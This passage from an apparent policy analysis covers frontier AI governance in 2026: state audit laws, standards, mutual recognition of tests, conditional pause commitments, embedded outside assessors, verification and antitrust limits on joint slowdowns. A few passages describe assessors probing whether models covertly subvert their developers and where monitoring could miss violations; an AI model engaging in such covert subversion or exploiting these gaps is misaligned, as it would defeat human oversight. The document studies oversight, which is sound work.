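On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent annual audits of developers' safety practices. The audits start in 2028 and cover companies that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million (Hunton, *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*). Developers publish redacted summaries, and the state's emergency agency and attorney general receive the full reports (National Law Review, *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*).

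The auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a company that promises little can pass easily. The law limits this by requiring the framework to describe how the company assesses catastrophic risk, including risk from models it uses only internally, and how it incorporates national and international standards. If the institutes' test methods became such standards, an auditor could ask why a company had not used them.

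CBS News reports in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* that the attorney general can seek up to $3 million per violation and that private citizens cannot sue under the law. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $3 million in about two days. At the unaudited rate above, OpenAI takes in that much in less than half an hour. The published summary may matter more than the penalty, because customers and insurers can read it.

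OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. They may expect the audits to cost them little, but their support also fits the middle range of the two-developer example, in which each company would accept a rule as long as it bound the other too. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that the state would be asking private auditors for "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work. Both may be right, since auditors can be competent and still lack agreed standards to measure against.

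California and New York do not require annual audits. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with one based on notifying people. The privacy group EPIC said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Congress could extend the Illinois approach to the whole country or prevent other states from copying it. A draft bill from June 2026 would have required licensed auditors to check the largest developers every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. It would also have written CAISI into law and frozen, for three years, state rules on how companies build AI, as Broadband Breakfast explains in *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Penalties for a three-month violation could reach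 about $90 million, thirty times the Illinois maximum for a single violation.

In July the draft's two sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from imposing new risk transparency, outside audit and incident reporting duties on developers, but would let states set conditions when they buy AI. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would preserve stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes, but Democrats take control of both houses in January.

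### From a test method to a legal requirement

To answer TechNet's objection, somebody has to turn the institutes' methods into standards. A standard is an agreed description of how to do something, and most standards are voluntary. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, points out that they can become binding when lawmakers refer to them in regulation. For a safety test, the route has five steps:

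1. An institute develops a method, and other institutes try it on the same model.
2. The institutes agree on the parts that give comparable results, as the Network did in its July guidance.
3. A country's standards organisation proposes the method to an international committee.
4. The committee's national delegations reach a consensus and publish the standard.
5. A government cites the standard in a law, a tender or a regulator's guidance.

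The main international standards committee for AI belongs jointly to two private organisations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It had 39 participating members in August 2024. Each country has one representative, usually its national standards organisation, so an institute can only advise that representative or put forward an expert for a working group. Fort argues that the institutes should do both. Most delegates are specialists in standards, not AI, and rely on domestic companies for technical knowledge, which gives those companies a chance to write rules that suit them.

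The committee works slowly and typically revises a standard every five years, although members can start sooner. A standard that prescribed a particular test, such as UK AISI's Zero Energy, would be out of date before publication. The committee could instead standardise the procedure, such as how testers choose a computing budget, check for cheating and report uncertainty, and leave the institutes to supply new tasks. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) similarly advises basing certificates on lasting criteria and adjusting technical criteria as the technology changes.

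Fort also describes a faster route, in which the institutes of the countries that signed the Seoul declaration set standards among themselves and submit them to ISO and the IEC later. A small group of similar countries could agree on safety thresholds sooner and revise them more often. But other countries, especially China, might reject standards they did not help write, and most institutes would need a wider mandate and more staff. Fort suggests a separate track between the United States and China for matters such as incident response plans, where they might agree more easily.

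The EU has already built standards into its law. Its AI Office oversees the work of CEN-CENELEC, the European standards organisations writing standards for the AI Act. The office also takes part in the Network, so a method that works in a joint test could reach European law while ISO is still discussing it.

Cihon and colleagues warn that certification commonly fails in two ways. A company may display the certificate without doing what it stands for, for example by running the required test with too little computing power to reveal what the model can do. Inspections can catch this. The programme may also miss its goal even when every company follows it faithfully, because the test does not measure the danger, a problem that only new research can correct.

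### Accepting another country's test

If ten governments each demanded their own test, a developer might have to pass ten. Under mutual recognition, each government would accept a test carried out by any of the others. *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that this would save resources and spare developers a lot of cost and bureaucracy.

It would also make a market-access condition easier to enforce. If a coalition of five countries required five separate tests, and each one after the first cost 0.5, testing would cost a developer 3 in total and leave it with 7 instead of 9. The coalition would then need 39 percent of the market to make skipping the tests unprofitable, but only 25 percent if its members accepted a single test.

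If countries accept one another's test results, developers may choose the most lenient tester. Suppose institutes in four countries each detect a certain fault in 90 percent of the models that have it, while an institute in a fifth country detects it in 30 percent and finishes a week sooner. A hurried developer will go to the fifth, and 70 percent of the faulty models tested there can then be sold in all five countries.

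Members could prevent this by assigning testers, for instance by lot, rather than letting developers choose them. They could also set a minimum standard and check that every institute meets it. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes two precedents. The IEC runs a system in which testing bodies review one another's work and participating countries may not repeat one another's tests. In aviation, China accepts foreign flight crew licences if the conditions for issuing them meet the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency.

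A country could also accept another's test results without accepting its judgment of whether the model is safe enough to sell. If Britain reported that a model completed a cyber-attack in two of ten attempts, Japan could use that figure and still set a stricter limit than Britain's. This would avoid a second test while leaving each government to decide how much risk it accepts. The developer would face different limits, but it could tell from one set of results where it was allowed to sell.

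Recognition also makes countries dependent on one another. *Safer together* warns that heavy reliance on partner institutes could be very damaging if political changes or diplomatic tensions ended the cooperation. The 2026 dispute over British access to American models shows that cooperation can end within weeks. An institute that had stopped running a type of test because a partner covered it would need months to rebuild the team, so each member should probably keep enough staff to repeat a sample of the others' tests.

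### Certifying countries instead of models

Trager and colleagues propose a more ambitious arrangement in which states would create an International AI Organization to set minimum standards for regulating civilian AI. It would certify countries rather than companies, checking whether each country had adopted the standards and could enforce them. National regulators would still oversee developers.

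Trade restrictions would enforce the certification scheme. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to those countries. After a lead time, a country would have to adopt these restrictions to keep its certificate.

Requiring members to write the restrictions into law in advance is meant to solve a common problem with international agreements. Punishing a country that breaks the rules is expensive, so each member hopes that another will do it. If the restrictions are already law in every member country, they apply unless somebody makes the effort to change them.

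The proposal includes one possible set of standards, under which countries would license three things:

- Frontier models, for example those trained with more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the Illinois threshold.
- The companies that train models above a certain size.
- Data centres, for example those with more than 1,000 advanced chips, which could not serve unlicensed companies.

Small countries that could not afford a regulator of their own could ask the international body to monitor companies for them.

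Trager and colleagues base the design on existing bodies. The International Maritime Organization audits how countries regulate shipping, and ports can detain or turn away ships from a country that falls below its standards. The Financial Action Task Force sets rules against money laundering. According to the paper, the share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. Aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when the International Civil Aviation Organization was founded, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers rose many thousandfold.

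These figures are encouraging but are weaker evidence than they appear. Aircraft improved enormously after 1944 for reasons unrelated to ICAO, and the paper acknowledges that trends in money laundering are hard to assess. AI models are also harder to trace than ships, because a harbour master can see where a ship is registered but a customs officer cannot tell which model wrote the software in a car. The importer would have to keep records, and inspectors would need a way to check them.

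The authors raise several objections to their own plan. The great powers all wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but their interests in AI diverge more. Some states might use the certifying body to learn rivals' secrets, which is one reason the plan leaves inspections of companies to national regulators. The certifying body would then depend on what those regulators told it, and a government that wanted its developers to win would have a reason to overstate how strictly it regulated them. If a large market left the agreement, others might follow until the obligation to enforce the agreement collapsed.

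Certifying countries rather than companies would also let a careless company in a certified country sell everywhere, while keeping a careful company in an uncertified country out of members' markets. If the United States failed or refused certification, members would have to bar models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google alike. Businesses and hospitals that already relied on those models would object, and the American government could cut off members' access to chips or the most capable models before they imposed a ban. Few governments could credibly threaten a ban then, so certification would work best on countries whose AI the members could do without.

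*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter account of the plan by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major players could start the regime and let trade draw in the rest. In the two-developer example, those founders would need about 15 percent of the market before either developer found it worthwhile to test. Below that share, their citizens would go without the barred models, and developers would have no commercial reason to change.

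## Verifying promises that developers keep only if their rivals do

Governments that cannot keep untested models out of enough of the market may still be able to help developers restrain one another. In the two-developer example, if each company pays for between 1/6 and 5/6 of the harm it causes, both would gain from an agreement to test. Each could therefore make a conditional commitment, a promise that binds it only as long as named rivals keep the same promise.

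For a single release, this promise gives a developer little reason to test. With b at 1/2, a developer gains 2 by breaking its promise even when it is sure that its rival will test. But developers release one model after another. If the rival finds out and stops testing too, both earn 7 instead of 9 on every later release. The developer that broke its promise gains 2 once and then loses 2 on each later release, so it does at least as well by keeping the promise if it values each release at least half as much as the one before.

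That threshold rises when cheating takes longer to discover. If a developer can skip the tests on two releases before its rival notices, it will keep its promise only if it values each release at least 71 percent as much as the one before. For three releases, the figure is 79 percent. Quick checking can therefore determine whether a promise holds. But it won't restrain a developer that expects its next model to decide the race, because it has no later releases to lose.

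### What a rival needs to know

A developer can rely on a rival's promise only if it can observe the promised action and a defined event triggers that action. Both sides must also trust whoever checks compliance, there must be a response to a breach, and every other serious rival must make the same promise.

Anthropic came close to a conditional commitment in a June 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds its own successor without human help. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the company as saying it would "expect" to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic wanted companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and said that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides.

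In *Coordinated Pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that developers agree to pause together. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, which pause work on similar models. The developers resume once they have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. Because its rivals stop too, a developer loses less ground by admitting a failure. A company that was behind could abuse this by claiming that its model had failed in order to halt the leaders, so an independent evaluator would have to confirm each result.

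### The promises developers have made

None of the main promises since 2024 meets all five requirements.

| Promise | Action | Trigger | Checker | Response to a breach | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Publish a safety framework; hold back a model if its risks are unmanageable | The company's own judgement of the risk | None in common | Public criticism | 16 companies at first, including one from China |
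| Amodei's September 2026 essay | Admit outside evaluators; slow down later | None yet for slowing down | The evaluators | Publication of their findings | Anthropic alone for the evaluators |
| Amodei's November 2026 essay | Wait before using a new model to improve the next | The end of training | A public agency, if Congress agrees | The agency could stop training or release | Anthropic alone, until there is a law |
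| White House accord, September 2026 | Set up controls and audits | Training or releasing a frontier model | An auditor for each company | None stated | Six American companies |
| OpenAI's agreements, November 2026 | Give four assessors access | None for slowing down | The assessors | Publication of their findings | OpenAI alone |

The companies that signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their models. According to Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit*, they also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not mitigate its risks. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the American signatories, alongside companies from Europe, the Middle East and Asia. China's Zhipu, now Z.ai, also signed.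 The UK government added further signatories in February 2025.

No government appears to have published a list of which companies kept these promises. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta later weakened what their own policies said about stopping, but this doesn't prove they broke their promises, because each company judges for itself whether it can manage a risk. Four developers had earlier agreed at Bletchley to let outsiders test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that by late April 2024 three of them had not given the British institute the agreed access.

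In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes a statement from that month, apparently the same text, that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The outlet says the leading labs themselves signed it. If only employees signed, the letter committed no company to anything, though managers could learn from it that people at rival firms shared their worry.

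In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He now thinks that spending an extra year or two studying current models could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies then agree to limit the pace of progress, and that governments later seek agreement with authoritarian states.

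Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objects that letting outsiders watch is different from slowing down. That is true, but a company that wants rivals to believe a later promise must first let others check what it does, which it can do without waiting for its rivals.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed principles for a law instead. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own and has moved the start of its next model's training from November to January. The 14-day wait is about a fifth of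 what Amodei wants for everyone, which may indicate how long Anthropic is willing to wait if its rivals don't.

The proposed law would also require risk assessments when a developer starts training a frontier model or using it internally, so developers could not avoid scrutiny by delaying the public launch. But thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could write a risk-reporting requirement that would be hard for xAI or Meta to game.

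The White House accord has a narrower purpose, and none of its signatories promised to slow down if the others did. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* names the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia. Each agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the arrangement. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or test method. One company could therefore hire a strict auditor and another a lenient one, and both would have kept their word.

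### Assessors inside the companies

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests models, were working in its offices. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the six have company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment staff, but may not see customer data, legally privileged exchanges or, generally, the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require cuts in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a cut without revealing what was removed.

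Other assessors have less freedom. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, is at this level.

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to employee-like access, but the agreements it signed on 16 November cover less. The table draws on accounts by ITPro and Mother Jones (*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). Alignment here means that a model does what its developer intends.

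| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would catch them | OpenAI selects the employees it may speak to |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own October proposal for such assessments |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance |
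| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish |

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms in detail. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and write two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

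Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that talking with staff helps an assessor find its blind spots (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

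These assessors could find serious faults that OpenAI has missed. But a rival deciding whether to keep its own promise would need them to keep confirming that OpenAI had not started a training run or skipped a test. Four organisations with separate, partly temporary mandates are poorly placed to do that.

An AI safety institute could fill some of the gaps. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own assessors, and an assessor that wants to be chosen again has a reason to be lenient. Taxpayers fund an institute, so it doesn't need developers as clients, although it may still need their permission to test. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Anthropic's proposal that the law should require evaluators without financial ties to the developer. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also calls on governments and industry to set standards for evaluators,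 which institutes could help write.

Institutes can also draw on secret knowledge. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits the two governments with deep expertise in national security and measurement. A private assessor may see that a model gives detailed advice about a pathogen but not know whether it would work, while an institute can ask government weapons experts.

The greatest advantage of safety institutes may be that they can examine several companies. METR keeps its team at Anthropic apart even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects trade secrets but also means the team cannot tell OpenAI whether Anthropic is keeping a promise. An institute that examined every developer on the same terms could announce that all of them had completed their tests, without revealing whose model was ahead.

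Institutes have no permanent staff inside AI companies and, outside the EU, no legal right to enter them. Their own governments may also favour domestic developers. A Chinese company would be unlikely to trust the American institute's findings about OpenAI, and British access to American models has already depended on the White House. A workable arrangement might therefore have private assessors observe the companies daily and institutes from two or more countries review the assessors' records. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* reports that UK AISI will propose international technical standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Those standards could include a common format for the records.

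### What a checker can confirm today

A large training run is relatively easy to observe because it occupies many chips for weeks. Suppose a developer promises not to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in the Illinois law. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would need 29 days to reach it. An assessor who compared the cluster's job records with its electricity use every week would have about four chances to notice the run before it passed the threshold.

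| What the developer promises | What a checker can examine | What the checker could miss |
|---|---|---|
| No large training run before a set date | Job records, chips and electricity use | A run on computers the developer has not disclosed |
| A limit on computing power for making models more capable | Records of which team used how much, and for what | Capability work under a safety label |
| Working safeguards | The live system, by attacking it | A weakness nobody has tried |
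| Tests before release | Dated plans, full test records and the model version | A test with too little effort behind it |
| A wait before using a new model in research | Records of who used the model, and interviews | Ideas that carry over from permitted work |

A checker can confirm that the model on sale is the one it tested by comparing digital fingerprints of the weights. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if any weight changes, and the developer can reveal it without handing over the model.

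Anthropic's 14-day wait would be harder to verify than a delayed training run. During the wait, staff may use the new model for safety and security research once the company has judged it safe for internal use. An assessor would have to judge the purpose of each project, because some work, such as finding better ways to detect faults in training data, could serve both safety and capability. Anthropic is also continuing small-scale research while it delays its main training run, some of which could make the run more productive when it starts.

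Claims about a model's intentions are even harder to verify. Apollo will assess OpenAI's models for subversion, meaning covert work against the developer. It will examine whether training rewarded subversion, whether demanding tests can provoke it, whether models have attempted it inside the company, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. One clear case would disprove a claim that subversion never happens, but failing to find one would not prove the claim.

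The records can overwhelm a small team. Mother Jones reports that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. METR's October proposal would give assessors of unreleased models roughly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee doing similar research. That would help them look in the right place, but they would also need enough time and staff.

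### When a joint slowdown is illegal

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually apply the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harm. But they treat some agreements, including those between competitors to limit output, as illegal "per se", whatever the reasons for them. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could put a joint slowdown in this category. The law firm says that a plan to fund safety research jointly, while each company sets its own timetable, would be much easier to defend.

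Courts may not accept safety as a defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 an engineering association argued before the US Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would lead to dangerous work. The court rejected this defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks judges might treat AI more leniently, since the danger could be catastrophic and falls largely on people outside the transaction, but he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to rely on that.

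The legal risk depends on how the developers organise the pause. Felstead compares the versions in Alaga and Schuett's scheme:

- If each company decides alone to pause, there is no agreement and little legal risk.
- If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another's work.
- If the companies promise one another to pause, a court may condemn the agreement per se.
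- If a law requires the pause, the companies are obeying the law rather than conspiring, and the problem largely disappears.

Notification, checking and penalties for cheating make a conditional commitment credible, but they also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. State attorneys general can sue as well as the federal government, and private parties can sue for three times their losses. Four subscribers to AI services have filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). According to Tom's Hardware, they allege that an agreement to slow development reduces the value of their subscriptions, although they accept that AI needs to slow down for safety. No court has decided whether the companies made such an agreement.

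Sharing safety information carries less antitrust risk than agreeing on a pace of development. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, US authorities said in 2014 that companies could generally exchange technical details of cyber-threats. The same reasoning probably covers model vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques. It may not cover capabilities, release dates or spending on training, because rivals compete on these. A developer could reduce the risk by giving such information to an institute rather than to its competitors, provided the institute didn't pass it on or use it to organise a private pact.

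American companies have lacked general guidance on working with competitors since December 2024, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department withdrew their guidelines. In February 2026 the two agencies opened a joint public inquiry into what should replace them. The inquiry covers collaboration in every industry, and several submissions asked for protection for AI safety work. Comments closed in May, and aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* later reported that the agencies had not yet issued replacements. Felstead wants new guidelines to state when a court should judge a safety pause under the rule of reason.

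A developer that wants an answer sooner can ask the Justice Department for a business-review letter stating whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, has offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. But letters and guidelines limit only what the agencies themselves do. States and private plaintiffs can still sue, although a court may find the agencies' position persuasive. Holland & Knight notes that an existing law on joint research also offers partial protection. Only Congress could provide a secure exemption, and Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked both Congress and the regulators for one.

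Developers disagree about whether they need an antitrust waiver to discuss safety. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for such discussions. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Both may be right, because Lehane was referring to safety talks, while a joint limit on the pace of development carries much more legal risk.

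Companies can also break European law by agreeing to do too little. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they cooperated on cleaner exhaust technology and then agreed not to go beyond the legal minimum. AI developers could make the same mistake by agreeing not to test for longer than a common standard requires. A shared standard is legally safer if each company remains free to exceed it.

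Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those that bring improvements, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain only necessary restrictions and leave enough competition. Developers would have to show that a joint pause met all four conditions, and the third would be hard to meet if each developer could have tested properly on its own. The UK's Competition Act 1998 has a similar prohibition and exemption. It also lets ministers exclude an agreement for exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy, so a British government could approve a specific pause without waiting for a new act of Parliament, though its approval would not protect the companies from an American lawsuit.

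### Whether safety is a cover for a cartel

Leading companies have an interest in rules that slow everyone down, because a pause preserves their lead. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called the combination of regulation and an antitrust exemption "moat-digging". According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, he also helps lead that force, so developers can expect his suspicion to affect policy beyond competition law. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of using safety as a pretext to build a cartel. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies".

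Safety rules can exclude competitors even when everyone involved is sincere. A company that helps choose the test for a dangerous capability can influence whether a rival's model passes. Members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing use the company's Mythos model, which others cannot buy, to look for flaws in critical software. There are good security reasons for restricting access, but it also gives members an advantage over competitors outside the group.

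David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, replies that agreements preventing a catastrophe increase output and help competition, and that existing law protects them. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, agrees that legitimate safety work needs no exemption but sees no need for companies to coordinate to sell safe products. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta similarly argues that developers will fix unsafe models themselves because customers won't buy them. Kanter's and Zuckerberg's argument is weakest where most of the harm falls on people who aren't customers.

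Officials cannot tell from higher profits whether an agreement is a cartel, because an honest agreement to test can raise profits too. In the two-developer example, the two tests cost 2 and prevent an expected harm of 12, so the public gains 10. This figure leaves out what customers lose by getting new models later. If they lose more than 10 in total, the agreement does more harm than good, however sincere the developers are. An official reviewing a proposed pause would therefore have to compare the danger it would prevent with the benefits it would delay.

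Felstead agrees that cartels deserve suspicion but argues for a narrow exception, with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion. The exception could expire after a few months, be open to any developer that met the same terms, and bar all discussion of prices and customers. An institute, rather than the leading companies, could set the threshold for a pause. It would still depend on those companies for access and much of its information, so it should publish its reasons for the threshold and let smaller developers challenge them.

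## Keeping governments with different priorities in one arrangement

An institute can test models and check developers' promises only as long as its government lets it, and the Network's member governments want different things from AI. The table compares their main bodies with those of India and China, which are not members. The sums are announced amounts covering different periods, so they are only a rough guide to size.

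| Body | Money and staff | Legal power over developers | Main priority | Frontier developers based there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AI Security Institute | About $80 million a year; more than 100 technical experts | None | National security | Google DeepMind, which belongs to an American company |
| US: CAISSI | About $10 million a year | None | Staying ahead of China; national security | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI |
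| EU: AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Can demand information, impose fines and restrict sales | Enforcing product law | Mistral, in France |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute | Part of a state IT agency | None | Guidance that businesses can use | None of the leaders |
| South Korea: AI Safety Institute | Part of a state research institute; about 30 staff planned in 2024 | None itself, but a national AI law took effect in January 2026 | Building a domestic industry | None of the leaders |
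| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | University centre that began with S$50 million in 2022 | None | Testing in many languages | None of the leaders |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years from 2024 | None | Research and public trust | Cohere, a smaller developer |
| Australia: AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million announced in 2025 | None | Advice to existing regulators | None of the leaders |
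| France: INESIA | A group of existing public bodies | None itself, but EU law applies | Innovation | Mistral |
| Kenya: government officials | No separate institute when the country joined | None | Development and inclusion | None |
| India: AI Safety Institute | A network of universities and other partners | None | Development and access | None of the leaders |
| China: AI Safety and Development Association | An association of existing research bodies | None itself, but the state vets public chatbots before launch | State control, development and catching up with the US | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai |

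The United States has the most frontier developers but one of the smaller budgets for testing their models. AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the American institute's allocation at about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget.

### What each priority lets a government sign

A government that sees AI mainly as a security problem will share findings about cyber-attacks or biological weapons with close allies, usually in secret, but has less interest in public reports. A government that wants its own companies to win may accept voluntary tests and a hotline for accidents, but it will resist giving a foreign body the power to delay a launch.

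The EU needs agreements that fit its AI Act. It can use the Network's test methods to enforce the act, but it could hardly accept a foreign certificate based on a weaker test than the act requires. Singapore and Japan helped lead the Network's tests in several languages, since a safeguard that fails outside English leaves many of their citizens unprotected. They can join almost any agreement on test methods, as long as someone pays for translation.

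Poorer countries often see the danger of AI differently from richer ones, a split that Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation discusses in an interview with Goldberg, in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*. A government whose citizens barely have access to advanced models may see being left out as a bigger risk than an accident in a Californian laboratory. It has good reason to sign an agreement that brings training, computing power or access to models, and to distrust one that lets a few rich countries decide who is licensed to build them. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* (2026) predicts that India will side with Washington on growth and technology while pressing the needs of developing countries.

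If an agreement includes only what every government already wants, it will probably contain little beyond test methods. Governments could agree on more by trading. Kenya, for example, could promise to report incidents within 24 hours in return for access to British testers, and each side would get something it values more than what it gives up.

### The race between governments

The two-developer example also applies to two countries. Suppose each country has one of the developers, and its government decides whether that developer must test. The government counts its developer's profit and the share of the harm, s, that falls on its own residents. If it requires the test, its developer loses 5 in testing costs and sales, as before, and its residents avoid an expected harm of 6s.

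The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it also bears a quarter of the harm, the test saves its residents 1.5 in harm and costs its developer 5. A government that counted only these two amounts would not require the test, whatever the other country did.

But each country also suffers when the other's model causes an accident. If neither government requires the test, each country ends up with 10 − 12s, which is 7 when s is 1/4. If both require it, each has 9. Two governments would therefore gain from an agreement if each bore more than 1/12 of the harm, whereas the two companies had to pay 1/6 of it before they wanted one.

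If both developers were American, Washington would not need an agreement with another country. Two tested models would be worth 18 to the country and two untested ones 20 − 3 = 17, so it would order both companies to test. In the example, only the foreign rival makes the American government hesitate. This fits how President Trump talks about AI, since AP describes winning the race against China as one of his top priorities. It does not prove that the rivalry explains American policy, because Trump may also think that the danger is small or that tests would prevent little of it.

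A country that has no developer and bears 3 percent of the harm loses 0.36 when both models go untested, and gains no sales. It will want strict rules, although the example ignores what its citizens give up when a model arrives late. But it has little to offer the two governments that would have to adopt those rules. Britain is close to this position. It cannot match the United States or China in computing power or number of developers, as The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) notes, so it has tried to lead the discussion about risks instead.

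### Paris, the new names and the trade dispute

In February 2025 about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris, but Britain and the United States refused. Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit that too much regulation could paralyse the technology. The British government gave nearly the opposite reason, complaining that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. It denied following the United States.

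The British defence is reasonable, because the declaration put no duty on any developer and signing it would have done little harm or good. But the refusal ended a run of summits, from Bletchley Park to Seoul, at which Britain had collected the signatures. It also meant that China signed the declaration without the two governments that have the most experienced testers.

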